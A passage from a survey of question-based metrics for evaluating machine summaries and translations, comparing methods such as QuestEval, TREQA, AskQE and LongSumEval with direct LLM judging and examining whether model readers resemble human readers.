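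QuestEval's results come from human ratings of 16 summarizers on 100 news articles. The table gives summary-level correlations.

| | Consistency | Relevance | Average of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Precision only | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Recall only | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-1, 11 reference summaries | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-1, one reference summary | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

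QuestEval was compared with ratings of consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency. As expected, precision does better on consistency and recall does better on relevance. Combining them gives the best average, but precision alone works better for an evaluator who cares only about factual errors. QuestEval also outperforms ROUGE without using any reference summaries. ROUGE loses about half its correlation when it has one reference instead of eleven, and most large collections have only one.

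ROUGE is a weak baseline for factual consistency, however. In the QAGS and QuestEval comparisons, the researchers calculated it only against reference summaries, not the source. Durmus and colleagues did calculate it against the source, but word overlap is a poor guide to whether a heavily reworded sentence is true. Entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, are a stronger baseline. Fabbri and colleagues tested question-based and entailment metrics on six collections of summaries labelled consistent or inconsistent. QuestEval had a balanced accuracy of 68.2%, well below the 75.7% of the best entailment model. QAFactEval, a carefully tuned question-based metric, did slightly better than that model, at 77.8%. Combining QAFactEval with an entailment model and tuning the combination on human labels raised this to 79.5%.

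An evaluator can read the questions and see which fact is wrong. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes question-based metrics as easier to interpret than entailment models but says they require a lot of computation. Scialom and colleagues found that QuestEval could avoid much of this computation. It normally produced 20 versions of each question, and cutting this to one lowered the average correlation only from 0.356 to 0.344.

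### Translations

Krubiński and colleagues entered MTEQA in the 2021 WMT competition for translation metrics and described the results in *MTEQA at WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (2021). In tests on the previous year's translations, the final version had an average correlation of 0.905 with human ratings for systems translating into English, compared with 0.854 for BLEU.

On single sentences, the metric was worse than a sentence-level version of BLEU in all five language pairs tested. The first version had negative correlations in four of the five, down to −0.58 for English to German. A sentence often contains only one or two answer phrases, so many translations of it probably got the same score. Adding answer phrases helped, which is consistent with this explanation. The correlation for German to English rose from 0.04 to 0.27, and the character-based comparison raised it further, to 0.33.

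MTEQA's system-level correlation also depended on which human ratings it was compared with. For eight systems, the researchers had a second set of judgments, in which experts had marked individual errors. For Chinese to English, MTEQA's correlation was 0.82 with the ordinary ratings and 0.63 with the expert ones. For English to German, it was 0.39 with the ordinary ratings and 0.76 with the expert ones. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, had correlations of 0.89 and 0.97 with the expert judgments for the two language pairs.

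## Large language models as question writers and readers

A large language model can write the questions, read the text and mark free-form answers, so these steps require only computing time. It can also write "why" and "how" questions, which the older metrics mostly left out because they built each question around a name or noun phrase.

Lincoln Laboratory's question writers never saw the machine output they were testing, but an evaluator who uses a model to write questions must decide whether to include the candidate texts in its prompt. The evaluator must also decide which text supplies the correct answers, how similar two answers must be to count as a match, and how many questions are enough. These choices can change the scores by more than the gap between competing metrics.

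### TREQA: choosing between literary translations

Fernandes and colleagues designed TREQA, a metric for picking the best of several translations of a paragraph. They expected learned metrics such as COMET, which are trained mostly on ratings of single sentences, to miss errors that only matter across a longer passage.

1. A language model reads the source paragraph, a human reference translation, or both, and writes questions with answers, all in English.
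2. A model reader answers each question from the candidate translation and again from the reference. If there is no reference, it uses the source.
3. A scoring program trained on human judgments of answers rates the match between the two answers from 1 to 5.
4. The average rating is the translation's score.

As a formula, this is

score = (1/n) × Σ ρ(aᵢ, rᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, aᵢ is the answer to question i from the candidate, rᵢ is the answer from the reference, and ρ is the rating of the match. If one translation gets 5, 5, 2 and 4 on four questions and another gets 5, 3, 2 and 4, the first wins by 4.0 to 3.5. Only the second question made a difference.

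Most questions about a paragraph will not distinguish two decent translations, and a few questions written without access to the translations can easily miss the one clause where they differ. One version of TREQA therefore gives the question-writing model all the candidate translations along with the reference or source. This breaks the usual rule against writing questions from the candidate, which exists because such questions can miss what the candidate left out. That is mostly not a problem here, because the model also has a trusted text and can ask about something that every candidate omitted.

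The other danger is that a candidate's mistake ends up in the answer key. This happened in TREQA, where the model often copied its answers from whichever candidate came first in the prompt. TREQA's accuracy rose sharply when the better translation came first and was below chance when the worse one did. Fernandes and colleagues therefore discarded the question writer's answers and generated new ones from the reference or source, which reduced the bias.

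Tests of TREQA used two sets of translations into English for which experts had picked the better of two versions. One had 180 pairs of machine-translated literary paragraphs from six languages. The other paired Google Translate's version of passages from German, French and Russian novels with a published human translation. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each metric agreed with the experts, where guessing would give 50%. "Error marking" means asking a model to list a translation's errors and computing a score from the list.

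| Metric | Literary, with reference | Literary, source only | German novels | French novels | Russian novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (source only: COMET-QE) | 62.2 | 46.1 | 37.3 | 33.3 | 51.3 |
| Error marking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 51.1 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Error marking, Qwen2.5-72B | | 55.0 | 55.3 | 44.0 | 55.3 |
| TREQA, GPT-4o, blind | 59.4 | 43.9 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| TREQA, GPT-4o, sees candidates | 65.0 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
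| TREQA, Sonnet, blind | 63.3 | 56.1 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 52.7 |
| TREQA, Sonnet, sees candidates | 58.3 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 58.0 |
| TREQA, Qwen, blind | 64.4 | 57.8 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 57.3 |
| TREQA, Qwen, sees candidates | 64.4 | 46.7 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

The best of TREQA's six versions chose correctly in 117 of 180 pairs (65.0%), and COMET did so in 112 (62.2%). A difference of five pairs could easily be chance, and the six versions averaged 62.5%, so TREQA and COMET are about equally good on this material. That is still a respectable result for TREQA, which was not trained on any human ratings, while COMET learned from years of them.

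TREQA did much worse on the novels, where it fell below 50% for French in every version. Asking Sonnet to mark errors directly worked best in all three languages. TREQA may have done worse because the experts often preferred the human translator's freer version, even though a literal machine translation preserves the facts needed to answer the questions just as well.

It is unclear whether showing the candidates to the question writer helps. On the novels, it improved all nine results by 0.7 to 7.3 points. On the literary paragraphs with a reference, it helped GPT-4o, hurt Sonnet and made no difference for Qwen.

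Chance also affects which questions the model writes. Fernandes and colleagues found that the question set could change even with the model's randomness switched off, because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic. When they let Qwen sample its questions five times, one run reached nearly 70% on the literary paragraphs. Seeing the candidate translations made the largest model's results on those paragraphs steadier. TREQA also has no equivalent of Orr and Small's trial readers, who exposed bad questions before the real test. Some of its questions were premised on an error in a candidate translation, and others were equally easy or hard with both translations.

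TREQA generally did worse without a reference, partly because the model reader then has to answer English questions from a Russian or Chinese paragraph. The researchers tested this skill on questions with known answers. When Qwen copied answers from an English text, their word overlap with the correct answers was 0.77. With the looser prompt that foreign texts require, the overlap fell to 0.46 on the English text and 0.32–0.36 on German, Russian and Chinese texts, partly because the answers became much longer.

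### AskQE: when nobody can read the translation

Ki and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the candidate back into English with Google Translate. Their metric, AskQE, is for an English speaker who can't read French but has to decide whether a French version of medical instructions is safe to send out. GPT-4o lists the facts in the source sentence, and a classifier removes any that contradict it. Llama-3 70B then writes questions about the sentence, usually three or four, and answers them from the original and from the back-translation. The user can see which answers differ, or the program can average their similarity into a score.

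ARPA's evaluators gave up back-translation because they could not tell the system's errors from the translator's. Ki and colleagues argue that a good translation program is unlikely to hide an error and at worst adds new ones, which would make the test too cautious. That is plausible for a wrong dose, but less so for errors that a program can correct as it translates. AskQE was worse than the other metrics at catching spelling errors, possibly because the back-translation corrected them.

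To see which errors the method detects, the researchers had GPT-4o add eight kinds of error to correct translations of COVID-19 material into five languages. AskQE's average score was 0.82 for misspellings and 0.50 for altered meanings, so it did distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. It had difficulty with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small." On real medical translations in which professional translators had marked the errors, the scores were much closer together, averaging 0.74 for translations with no significant error and 0.69 for those with a critical one.

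The best version of AskQE had a rank correlation of 0.265 with the translators' judgments. This was higher than any competing metric's, but it means that AskQE ordered only about 63% of pairs of translations the way the translators did.

Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject a translation. AskQE's decisions matched those implied by the translators' marks 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best competing metric. They also tried a rule that rejects a translation only if more than five answers differ. With an average of 3.4 questions per translation, that rule must have accepted nearly everything, and it still scored 74.2%. The 75.75% is therefore probably only slightly better than accepting every translation. No English speakers took part in the simulation, so it is unknown whether seeing the questions would help people decide.

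### LongSumEval: summaries of long documents

The metric in *LongSumEval* tests summaries in both directions, as QuestEval did. An open model writes 6 to 12 questions from the document, ranked by importance, and 4 to 10 question-answer pairs from the summary. It then answers each set of questions using the other text, or replies "unanswerable."

coverage = document questions that the summary answers / all document questions

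consistency = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ, counting only values of sᵢ above 0.6

Here n is the number of questions written from the summary, and sᵢ is the similarity between the summary's and the document's answers to question i. If four answers have similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, consistency is 1.7/4, or about 0.43. As in QuestEval, coverage gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. The model also selects the important facts, whereas SUMMAC used a topic to identify them and QAEval uses a human-written summary.

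The researchers compared the scores with human ratings on seven collections of summaries. The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse) for the larger of their two models, with answer similarity measured by word overlap.

| Collection | Coverage: LongSumEval | Coverage: QuestEval | Consistency: LongSumEval | Consistency: QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
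| News (SummEval) | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| News (CNN/*Daily Mail*, from QAGS) | | | 0.311 | 0.173 |
| News (XSum, from QAGS) | | | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| Scientific papers | 0.443 | −0.273 | 0.455 | 0.273 |
| Government reports | 0.515 | −0.364 | 0.121 | −0.182 |
| Reddit posts | 0.262 | 0.161 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| Patents | 0.738 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.000 |

The new metric did better than QuestEval on every collection, though on some only barely. The widest gap was on government reports, where the new metric's correlation with human raters was 0.515 and QuestEval's was −0.364. The correlations on these reports are multiples of 1/66, and the 12 systems tested form 66 pairs, so they seem to compare whole systems rather than single summaries. If so, the new metric put 50 of the 66 pairs in the same order as the human raters, and QuestEval put 21. With only 12 systems, QuestEval's negative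 correlation could be chance, so QuestEval is better described as useless on these reports than as reliably wrong.

SummaQA, which makes fill-in-the-blank questions from the source, was a stronger competitor. On coverage, it tied with the new metric at 0.500 for news and reached 0.527 for patents. QAEval's correlation for coverage was exactly 0 on four of the five collections, although Deutsch and colleagues had found it good at ranking systems. QAEval may not have run as designed in this experiment, so the comparison with it means little.

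The documents were probably also shorter than *LongSumEval* reports. It gives an average of about 27,600 words for the government reports and 2,160 words for the SummEval news articles, but according to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the longest source text in its SummEval prompts had 540 words. *LongSumEval*'s figures are probably character counts, in which case the government reports averaged around 4,500 words.

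The number of questions changed the results without a clear pattern. On scientific papers, the correlation for coverage was 0.667 with 3 to 6 questions, 0.443 with 6 to 12, 0.394 with 9 to 15, and 0.576 with 12 to 18. The researchers suggest that long documents may need either a few well-chosen questions or very many. The variation could also be noise, which is likely with only 12 systems.

Three people checked the model's questions and answers. They judged that 92% of the questions asked for key information and 98% had an answer in the document, but that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. Of the answers that gave information, 99% were consistent with the text. About a quarter of all the answers were "no answer," and 87.5% of these were justified. QAEval's model reader had done badly at recognizing when a question had no answer in the text.

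#### Rewriting summaries to answer the missed questions

The metric records which questions a summary failed to answer, so the researchers gave that list to a model and asked it to revise the summary. For factual errors, they supplied the question and the document's answer. Average coverage of the patent summaries rose from 0.549 to 0.767. Among those that started below 0.60, it rose 84%, from 0.430 to 0.790. The gains on medical papers were similar, while news articles and scientific papers improved less. On scientific papers, consistency fell from 0.778 to 0.732, so the revisions added some errors along with the missing content.

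These gains are weak evidence that the summaries got better, because the same metric guided the rewriting and measured the result. The model had the list of questions when it revised the summaries, and the second test probably repeated most of them, since the researchers ran the question writer with almost no randomness. If the questions did change, some low-scoring summaries would have scored higher anyway because they had been unlucky the first time. Coverage also has no penalty for length, so the revised summaries may have scored higher just by being longer.

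Van Slype's warning about fixed test texts also applies here. A fairer test would use half of the questions for the rewriting and the other half for scoring, or ask people to compare the old and new summaries without knowing which was which. The method could well pass, because a list of missing facts is more useful to a writer, human or program, than a score of 0.43.

### Questions written once and reused

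An evaluator needs to write the questions about a document only once, however many systems summarize it, so people can still write them. For *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers wrote 8,652 question-answer pairs on the human summaries of 500 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, about 17 per summary. They wrote a few questions for each verb, such as who developed a vaccine and what that firm developed. A machine-generated summary that mentions the vaccine's development but not the firm gets credit for one of the two, while the Pyramid Method, which counts whole facts, would give it none.

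Judges see each of these questions with its answer, rather than answering it themselves, and decide whether the summary contains that information, much as SUMMAC's evaluators did in 1998. The score is the share of question-answer pairs whose information appears in the summary.

Judging the systems costs much more than writing the questions. Writers were paid $0.32 per verb, so the questions for all 500 summaries cost about $1,200, not counting the checks by other workers. To judge ten systems, three people worked on each verb's questions, at $0.20 each. This cost about $2,300 for 50 of the articles, and the researchers stopped there because of their budget. Judging the ten systems on all 500 articles would have cost about $23,000, and each new system would add about $2,300.

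A model can take over the judging. Given five examples, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 85 out of 100 against the majority decisions of the human judges. When Zhang and colleagues combined human-written questions with GPT-4o's judgments, the metric put 44 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as the human scores. When a program also wrote the questions, the metric matched the human order for 39 pairs. A small model trained for this style of question worked best as the question writer, ahead of GPT-4o. Paying people to write the questions looks like good value if the same documents will be used for years.

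Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues proposed a fully automatic version in *Preserving What Matters* (September 2026). They were responding to a problem at the software company ServiceNow, where they had been asking a model to rate summaries and the ratings had become too similar to help them choose a system. On 445 contracts, the average scores of eight summarizers for avoiding invented content differed by only 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. On three public collections, every system averaged at least 9.97 on the same criterion, on a scale of 1 to 10.

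Their solution is to have GPT-4.1 read each document once and list its facts, its key questions and the attributes of the people and things it mentions. The model labels each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail. Every summary of the document is then scored against the same list. For questions, the formula is

QPS = (main questions answered / all main questions) × (1 − supporting questions answered / all supporting questions)

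Suppose a document has 5 main questions and 10 supporting ones, and a summary's score is the fraction of main questions it answers times the fraction of supporting questions it leaves unanswered. A short summary that answers 4 main and 2 supporting questions scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A longer one that answers all 5 main and 6 supporting questions scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. A complete copy of the document scores 0, which solves the old problem of the longest summary winning. But the formula penalizes every supporting detail, even though someone who needs the details would prefer the longer summary.

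QPS scores on the contracts ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, but this spread doesn't show that QPS ranks the systems correctly. Fahimi and colleagues leave a comparison with human preferences to future work. One reason for caution is that human-written summaries of screenshots of software problems scored 0.60, lower than those from all eight models. Either the models are now better than people at sticking to the main points, or GPT-4.1 and the human writers disagreed about what the main points were.

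Direct judgments don't always cluster, either. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) had five leading models rate and rank summaries written by people and by the models themselves, excluding each model's judgments of its own work. The human summaries beat each model's summaries in 70 to 95% of comparisons, close to the 66 to 90% found with crowd workers. The model judges preferred the human summaries mainly for informativeness and faithfulness. This setup differs from ServiceNow's in two ways that probably matter. The judges ranked six summaries side by side, and the gap between people and models may be larger than the gaps among models.

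### Compared with asking for a rating

The obvious alternative to writing questions and comparing answers is to ask a model for a rating. The prompt in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* contains a criterion, the source text and the summary, and tells the model to return only a number from 1 to 5.

Language models' ratings of summaries agree moderately well with those of experts. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two recent open models rate the SummEval news summaries. Agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on fluency was negative, possibly in part because the instructions penalized formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Crowd workers had also disagreed with the experts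 about fluency.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the models' internal activity during judging. The classifiers usually agreed with the experts better than the printed scores did, and their agreement on fluency reached about 0.6. The test set included summaries of articles that were also in the training data, so the classifiers may have learned something about particular articles. Still, direct ratings seem to be inaccurate partly because they reduce a judgment to one number.

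Three studies compared questions with direct judgments on the same material.

| Study | Task | Agreement with | Questions | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Literary paragraphs, source only | Expert preferences | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Novels, average of three languages | Expert preferences | 52.4% | 59.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ranking ten summarizers | Human judgments of the same kind of questions | 0.73 | 0.42 |
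| Dejl and colleagues | Finding missing information | Known gaps in the answers | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the best version of each method. The question-based method has its clearest advantage on summarization, but the comparison favours it because the human scores came from judging question-answer pairs. The direct judge was not given this definition of quality, and even ROUGE-1, at 0.56, agreed with the human scores better than it did.

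The last row comes from *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which tests three methods of detecting whether an answer to a user's question leaves out relevant facts from a set of background texts. The question-based method writes questions about all the texts, drops those irrelevant to the user, answers the rest from each text and compares the answers. The second method breaks the texts into single statements and checks which ones imply which. It was the least accurate of the three, and needs 2,360 comparisons for an answer with 10 statements and background texts with 40. The direct method gives a model everything at once and asks what is missing.

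The direct method was at least as accurate as the question-based method, and its advantage was larger when people checked the output by hand. In 50 cases, its lists of included and missing facts were fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the question-based method, where each extra step is another chance for an error. But the direct method's accuracy depended much more on the model used. Its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.044 across five models, compared with 0.009 for the question-based method. With some models, it failed to recognize the same fact in different words when the background texts were long. Dejl and colleagues also worry about models evaluating models, but argue that judging in small steps against given texts reduces this concern.

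Evaluating text with questions doesn't remove the biases of model judges. When a model compares two summaries, its verdict can change with their order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that this happened least when the judge could declare a tie and had to reflect on each criterion separately. TREQA's question writer had the same order bias when it copied answers from the first candidate. Evaluators can at least see and fix this bias, because the copied answers are visible.

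The strongest argument for using questions is that people can check the results. When systems in one of Fahimi and colleagues' tests had to summarize several documents in 100 words, their ratings for avoiding invented content fell by about 5 points out of 10 because the judge treated omitted details as invented content. Counts of preserved facts showed that the systems had dropped supporting details. A direct judge can also give an explanation if asked, and the direct method in Dejl and colleagues' study listed the missing facts, but a list from one long answer is harder to check than a question with two short answers beside it.

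Rating a text directly usually takes less computation than testing it with questions. To choose between two translations with ten questions, TREQA needs one call to write the questions and 30 to answer them, while marking errors directly takes two calls. The difference in computation is smaller than these counts suggest, because Fernandes and colleagues found that a much smaller model could answer the questions with little loss of accuracy. With a reference, replacing the 72-billion-parameter reader with a 7-billion one lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.1%. Without a reference, the same change raised accuracy.

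When a model evaluates how well several summaries cover a long document, reusing one set of questions can require less reading than judging each summary directly. With a 4,500-word report and 12 summaries of about 450 words each, a direct judge has to read the report with every summary, about 59,000 words in total. A model that writes its questions from the report once and then reads only the summaries reads about 10,000 words, although it also has to write the questions and answers. This advantage disappears for factual consistency, because the questions then come from each summary and the model has to reread the report every time.

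## Whether a model reader can stand in for a human reader

The metrics that use a model as the reader assume that its answers show what a person would have understood. The case for this has three parts:

- The model answers only from the candidate text, so its score reflects what the text conveys.
- The model gets questions wrong where people would, so a text that scores badly with the model would also be hard for people.
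- The model's mistakes are unrelated to those of the system that wrote the text, so the reader won't overlook the writer's errors.

An evaluator who only wants to rank systems can use a model that reads much better than any person, as long as its score falls whenever a person's would. Agrawal and Carpuat's model reader, for example, ranked simplification programs in much the same order as their human readers did.

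### What the model already knows

Pfafflin needed a no-text baseline because engineers already know some engineering, and models know far more. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested six models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that pairs each question with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, the models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, and concluded that they most likely knew enough biomedicine to answer. If an evaluator used such questions to compare two translations of a medical paper, only 11 to 36% of the above-chance performance would depend on the translations.

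How well a model can answer without reading the text depends on the questions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from web pages it looks up. Without the pages, the model could still give most of its correct answers on one benchmark, but almost none on another that involved financial figures. In *SpecRead* (2026), a benchmark on hardware specifications, accuracy without the document was 0% on one type of question and 30% on another.

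A no-text baseline can't detect every use of prior knowledge, however. Some *SpecRead* questions require the model to find a contradiction planted in a specification, which is impossible without the document, so the baseline is uninformative for them. But a model given the document may notice the change because it remembers the original specification. Similarly, a model that knows a famous novel might recognise a garbled sentence in a translation and answer from the original, even if it could not have answered without that cue.

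Where a baseline works, an evaluator can correct for it in two ways. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, subtract accuracy without the text (b) from accuracy with it (p) and call the result "text informativity". The formula (p − b)/(1 − b) also divides that difference by the largest gain possible. Both corrections rank candidate texts identically if the reader and questions stay the same, but they can give different answers about which reader a text helped more. Suppose people score 55% without a text and 85% with it, while a model scores 70% and 95%. The text helped people more by subtraction (30 points against 25) but helped the model more by the formula (83% against 67%).

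Getting a model to guess can also be difficult. Llama 2 often replied that it couldn't judge without seeing the text, so Säuberli and Clematide had to compare the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Counting those replies as wrong would have made the baseline too low.

Another remedy is to use a model that knows very little, such as those trained on anonymised text in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026). An ordinary model with 3 billion parameters answered 39.7% of SQuAD's Wikipedia questions without the passage, compared with 1.9% for its anonymised counterpart. These models are small, and a comprehension test would also need them to follow long or badly written texts.

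The wording of a question can give its answer away too. In their main experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had models judge whether one sentence follows from another, with and without the nouns. On MNLI, a widely used benchmark, every system that answered without reasoning first kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance when the nouns were deleted. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, these systems kept 14 to 29%. MNLI's writers had left cues, such as putting "not" or "never" in false statements. When the nouns were deleted from new items that none of the models could have seen, all eight models did better on items in MNLI's style than on items written to avoid its cues. If a question writer left similar cues, a model reader could score well on a text that conveyed very little.

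### Questions that inherit the candidate's errors

Guidroz and colleagues wrote their questions from the original texts without seeing the simplified ones, so the simplified texts could not influence the questions. Metrics that look for factual errors can't use this method, because their questions have to be about the claims in the text being evaluated.

*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) shows how a metric can mark correct parts of a summary as errors even when its model reader answers properly. In one example, a summary says that somebody has been collecting matchbox labels for the past 15 years, but the article mentions only the matchbox labels, not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the metric uses the summary to generate a question with that answer, such as "What have I been collecting for 15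 years?" The article contains no answer to that question, so a good model reader replies "no answer", and the metric wrongly marks "matchbox labels" as an error.

The researchers tested QuestEval (using only the questions it generates from the summary) and QAFactEval on 346 news summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. They compared them with a trivial rule that counts a noun, number, adjective or pronoun as an error if the word doesn't appear in the article. The question-based metrics were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the comparison methods at deciding whether a summary contained any error. The trivial rule beat both metrics at finding which phrases were wrong on all three sets of summaries.

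The table gives figures for two of the three sets. The first row covers only summaries that contained an error.

| | QuestEval, CNN/*Daily Mail* | QuestEval, XSum | QAFactEval, CNN/*Daily Mail* | QAFactEval, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that copied an error from the summary | 26% | 48% | 45% | 99% |
| Correct phrases accepted, if the question copied no error | 99% | 56% | 93% | 65% |
| Correct phrases accepted, if the question copied an invented detail | 94% | 31% | 65% | 64% |

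QAFactEval copied more errors because its questions are longer. Copied details usually made the metrics reject more correct phrases, but the difference was negligible for QAFactEval on XSum, where it did poorly either way.

To see whether better questions would help, the researchers replaced QAFactEval's automatic questions with 2,186 written by people, in short, intermediate and long versions, for 150 of the summaries. No length located errors better than the automatic questions did. The long questions copied errors from the summaries, and the short ones were often ambiguous. For example, one summary mentions heavy rain only in Cambridgeshire, but the article names several places, so a reader could reasonably answer "Where was there heavy rain?" with "Norfolk and Lincolnshire". Choosing the best question for each phrase in hindsight did help, but an evaluator can't do that without already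 knowing where the errors are.

Human readers would also have trouble with questions that assume something the article doesn't contain. Kamoi and colleagues considered having people answer the questions, but decided that the task made no sense in such cases.

Errors copied from a summary into the questions do little harm to its overall score, because they occur only when the summary already contains an error. But they weaken the strongest argument for question-based metrics, that an evaluator can see from the questions which fact is wrong. Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment models instead of these metrics. Their objection doesn't apply to coverage, because questions written from the source or a reference can't contain errors copied from the candidate unless the question writer also sees the candidate, as in one version of TREQA.

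### Failing where people fail

Säuberli and Clematide had people and models answer the same comprehension questions about German news stories simplified for intermediate learners. Six native speakers answered questions on ten of the stories, first by guessing without the text and then with it. With the text, GPT-4's answers agreed with theirs at 0.724 on average (0 is chance), compared with 0.683 among the six people. Llama 2 reached 0.651. GPT-4 was more accurate than the people both with and without the text, but most of its advantage disappeared when accuracy without the text was subtracted from accuracy with it. On questions written by people, this difference, called text informativity, was 0.294 for the human readers and 0.267 for GPT-4.

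This is good evidence that GPT-4 reads easy, well-written text much as an educated native speaker does. But neither had many chances to fail, and a comprehension test is most useful when the text is bad.

Models can understand text that most people could not. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in short news passages, producing text like "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". They measured how much of its accuracy GPT-4 kept, relative to a baseline in which random letters replaced the words. It kept 87.8%, while weaker models lost much more. No people took this test, but they would presumably have done far worse. An evaluator who used GPT-4 as the reader would have concluded that scrambling every word destroys about an eighth of a text's content.

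Difficult grammar produces a similar gap. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 models questions about sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The correct answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is no, because the sentence doesn't say he did. People averaged 28.3% correct across seven kinds of difficult sentence, while GPT-5 reached 88.9% when allowed to reason at length. Even with little reasoning, GPT-5 scored 98% on sentences with one clause nested inside another, compared with 32% for people.

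Each difficult sentence also had a plainer version. Weak models tended to do badly on both versions, and strong models tended to do well on both. Models in between did better on the plainer version, as people did. A test of a simplification program that used a strong model might therefore show no improvement, even if the simplified sentences were easier for people. A middling model would be a better choice, but the right strength varied with the type of sentence.

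The procedure exaggerates how hard the sentences are for people. People saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. On sentences like the one about the deer, they got only 19% right even with the plain version. Readers with the text in front of them would surely do better.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 openly available models on 756 reading questions from US school tests and Cambridge English exams. It compared the probability that each model gave to the correct option with the share of test takers who chose it. The correlations were highest on the Cambridge questions for lower-intermediate learners, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model.

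The models were particularly poor at predicting which wrong options would attract people. Even after the researchers used the human answers to adjust each model's confidence, only a few very large models beat a simple rule that treated all wrong options as equally tempting, and they did so only on those same Cambridge questions. A model reader may therefore miss the kind of misreading that Agrawal and Carpuat's human readers revealed.

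#### Making the model read like a child

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found that telling models to answer like children did not bring their scores down to children's level. They used 750 questions on 156 texts, answered by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. Half of the pupils were the target, and the other half were used to measure how closely one group of real children matches another. The target pupils averaged 68.7%, while six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, including getting some questions wrong, averaged 95.6 to 98.5%.

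The researchers then limited what the model could remember. In one version, it read the text once and wrote down at most four facts. In the other, it searched the text for at most two facts relevant to each question. In both, the model then answered from its notes, without the text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the correlation between how hard each question was for pupils and how hard it was for the simulated readers.

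| Reader | Gap from the pupils' average score | Agreement on which questions are hard |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 2.6 points | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.409 |
| Model told to act like a fifth-grader | 27.9 points | 0.241 |
| Model with four facts from one reading | 3.7 points | 0.301 |
| Model with two facts per question | 23.8 points | 0.455 |

The four-fact reader's average was nearly the same as the pupils', but it missed different questions from the pupils. Random guessing agreed better with the pupils on which questions were hard, presumably because guesses succeed more often on true/false questions than on questions with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found hardest. The two-fact reader agreed best with the pupils on difficulty, though only slightly better than guessing, and its average was still far too high.

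A third approach, randomly changing some of the model's correct answers to wrong ones, matched the average score exactly but left almost no agreement on difficulty. So a model reader with a realistic average score may still not help an evaluator find the parts of a text that people would struggle with. The study also used only texts written for schoolchildren, so it is unknown whether a model with limited memory would react to a bad translation as a child would.

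#### Effort

Even if a model missed the same questions as people, its score would not measure the extra time that readers such as Pfafflin's engineers spend on a bad text. Effort still matters for current translations. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and machine translations of recent novels. They found the machine versions "fine" but preferred the human ones in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, for their ease, clarity and immersive quality. Questions about the plot would probably have shown little difference between the two.

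An evaluator could use the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers as a measure of effort. But they would first need to check this measure against human reading times, which Amouyal and colleagues, for example, did not collect.

### Errors that the reader shares with the writer

One model can now translate a text, write questions about it and answer them. If it misunderstands a Russian idiom while translating, it may make the same mistake when it writes questions and an answer key from the Russian. Its answer based on the translation would then match the key, and the translation would score a point for the error.

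Suppose a translation gets 10% of the facts wrong. If the question writer independently gets 10% wrong, the test will catch at least nine in ten of the translation's errors and raise some false alarms. If the question writer gets the same 10% wrong in the same way, the test will catch none of the errors and the translation will score 100%. A human reference translation prevents this because the answers come from a person's reading of the source. Metrics that use only the source lack this protection.

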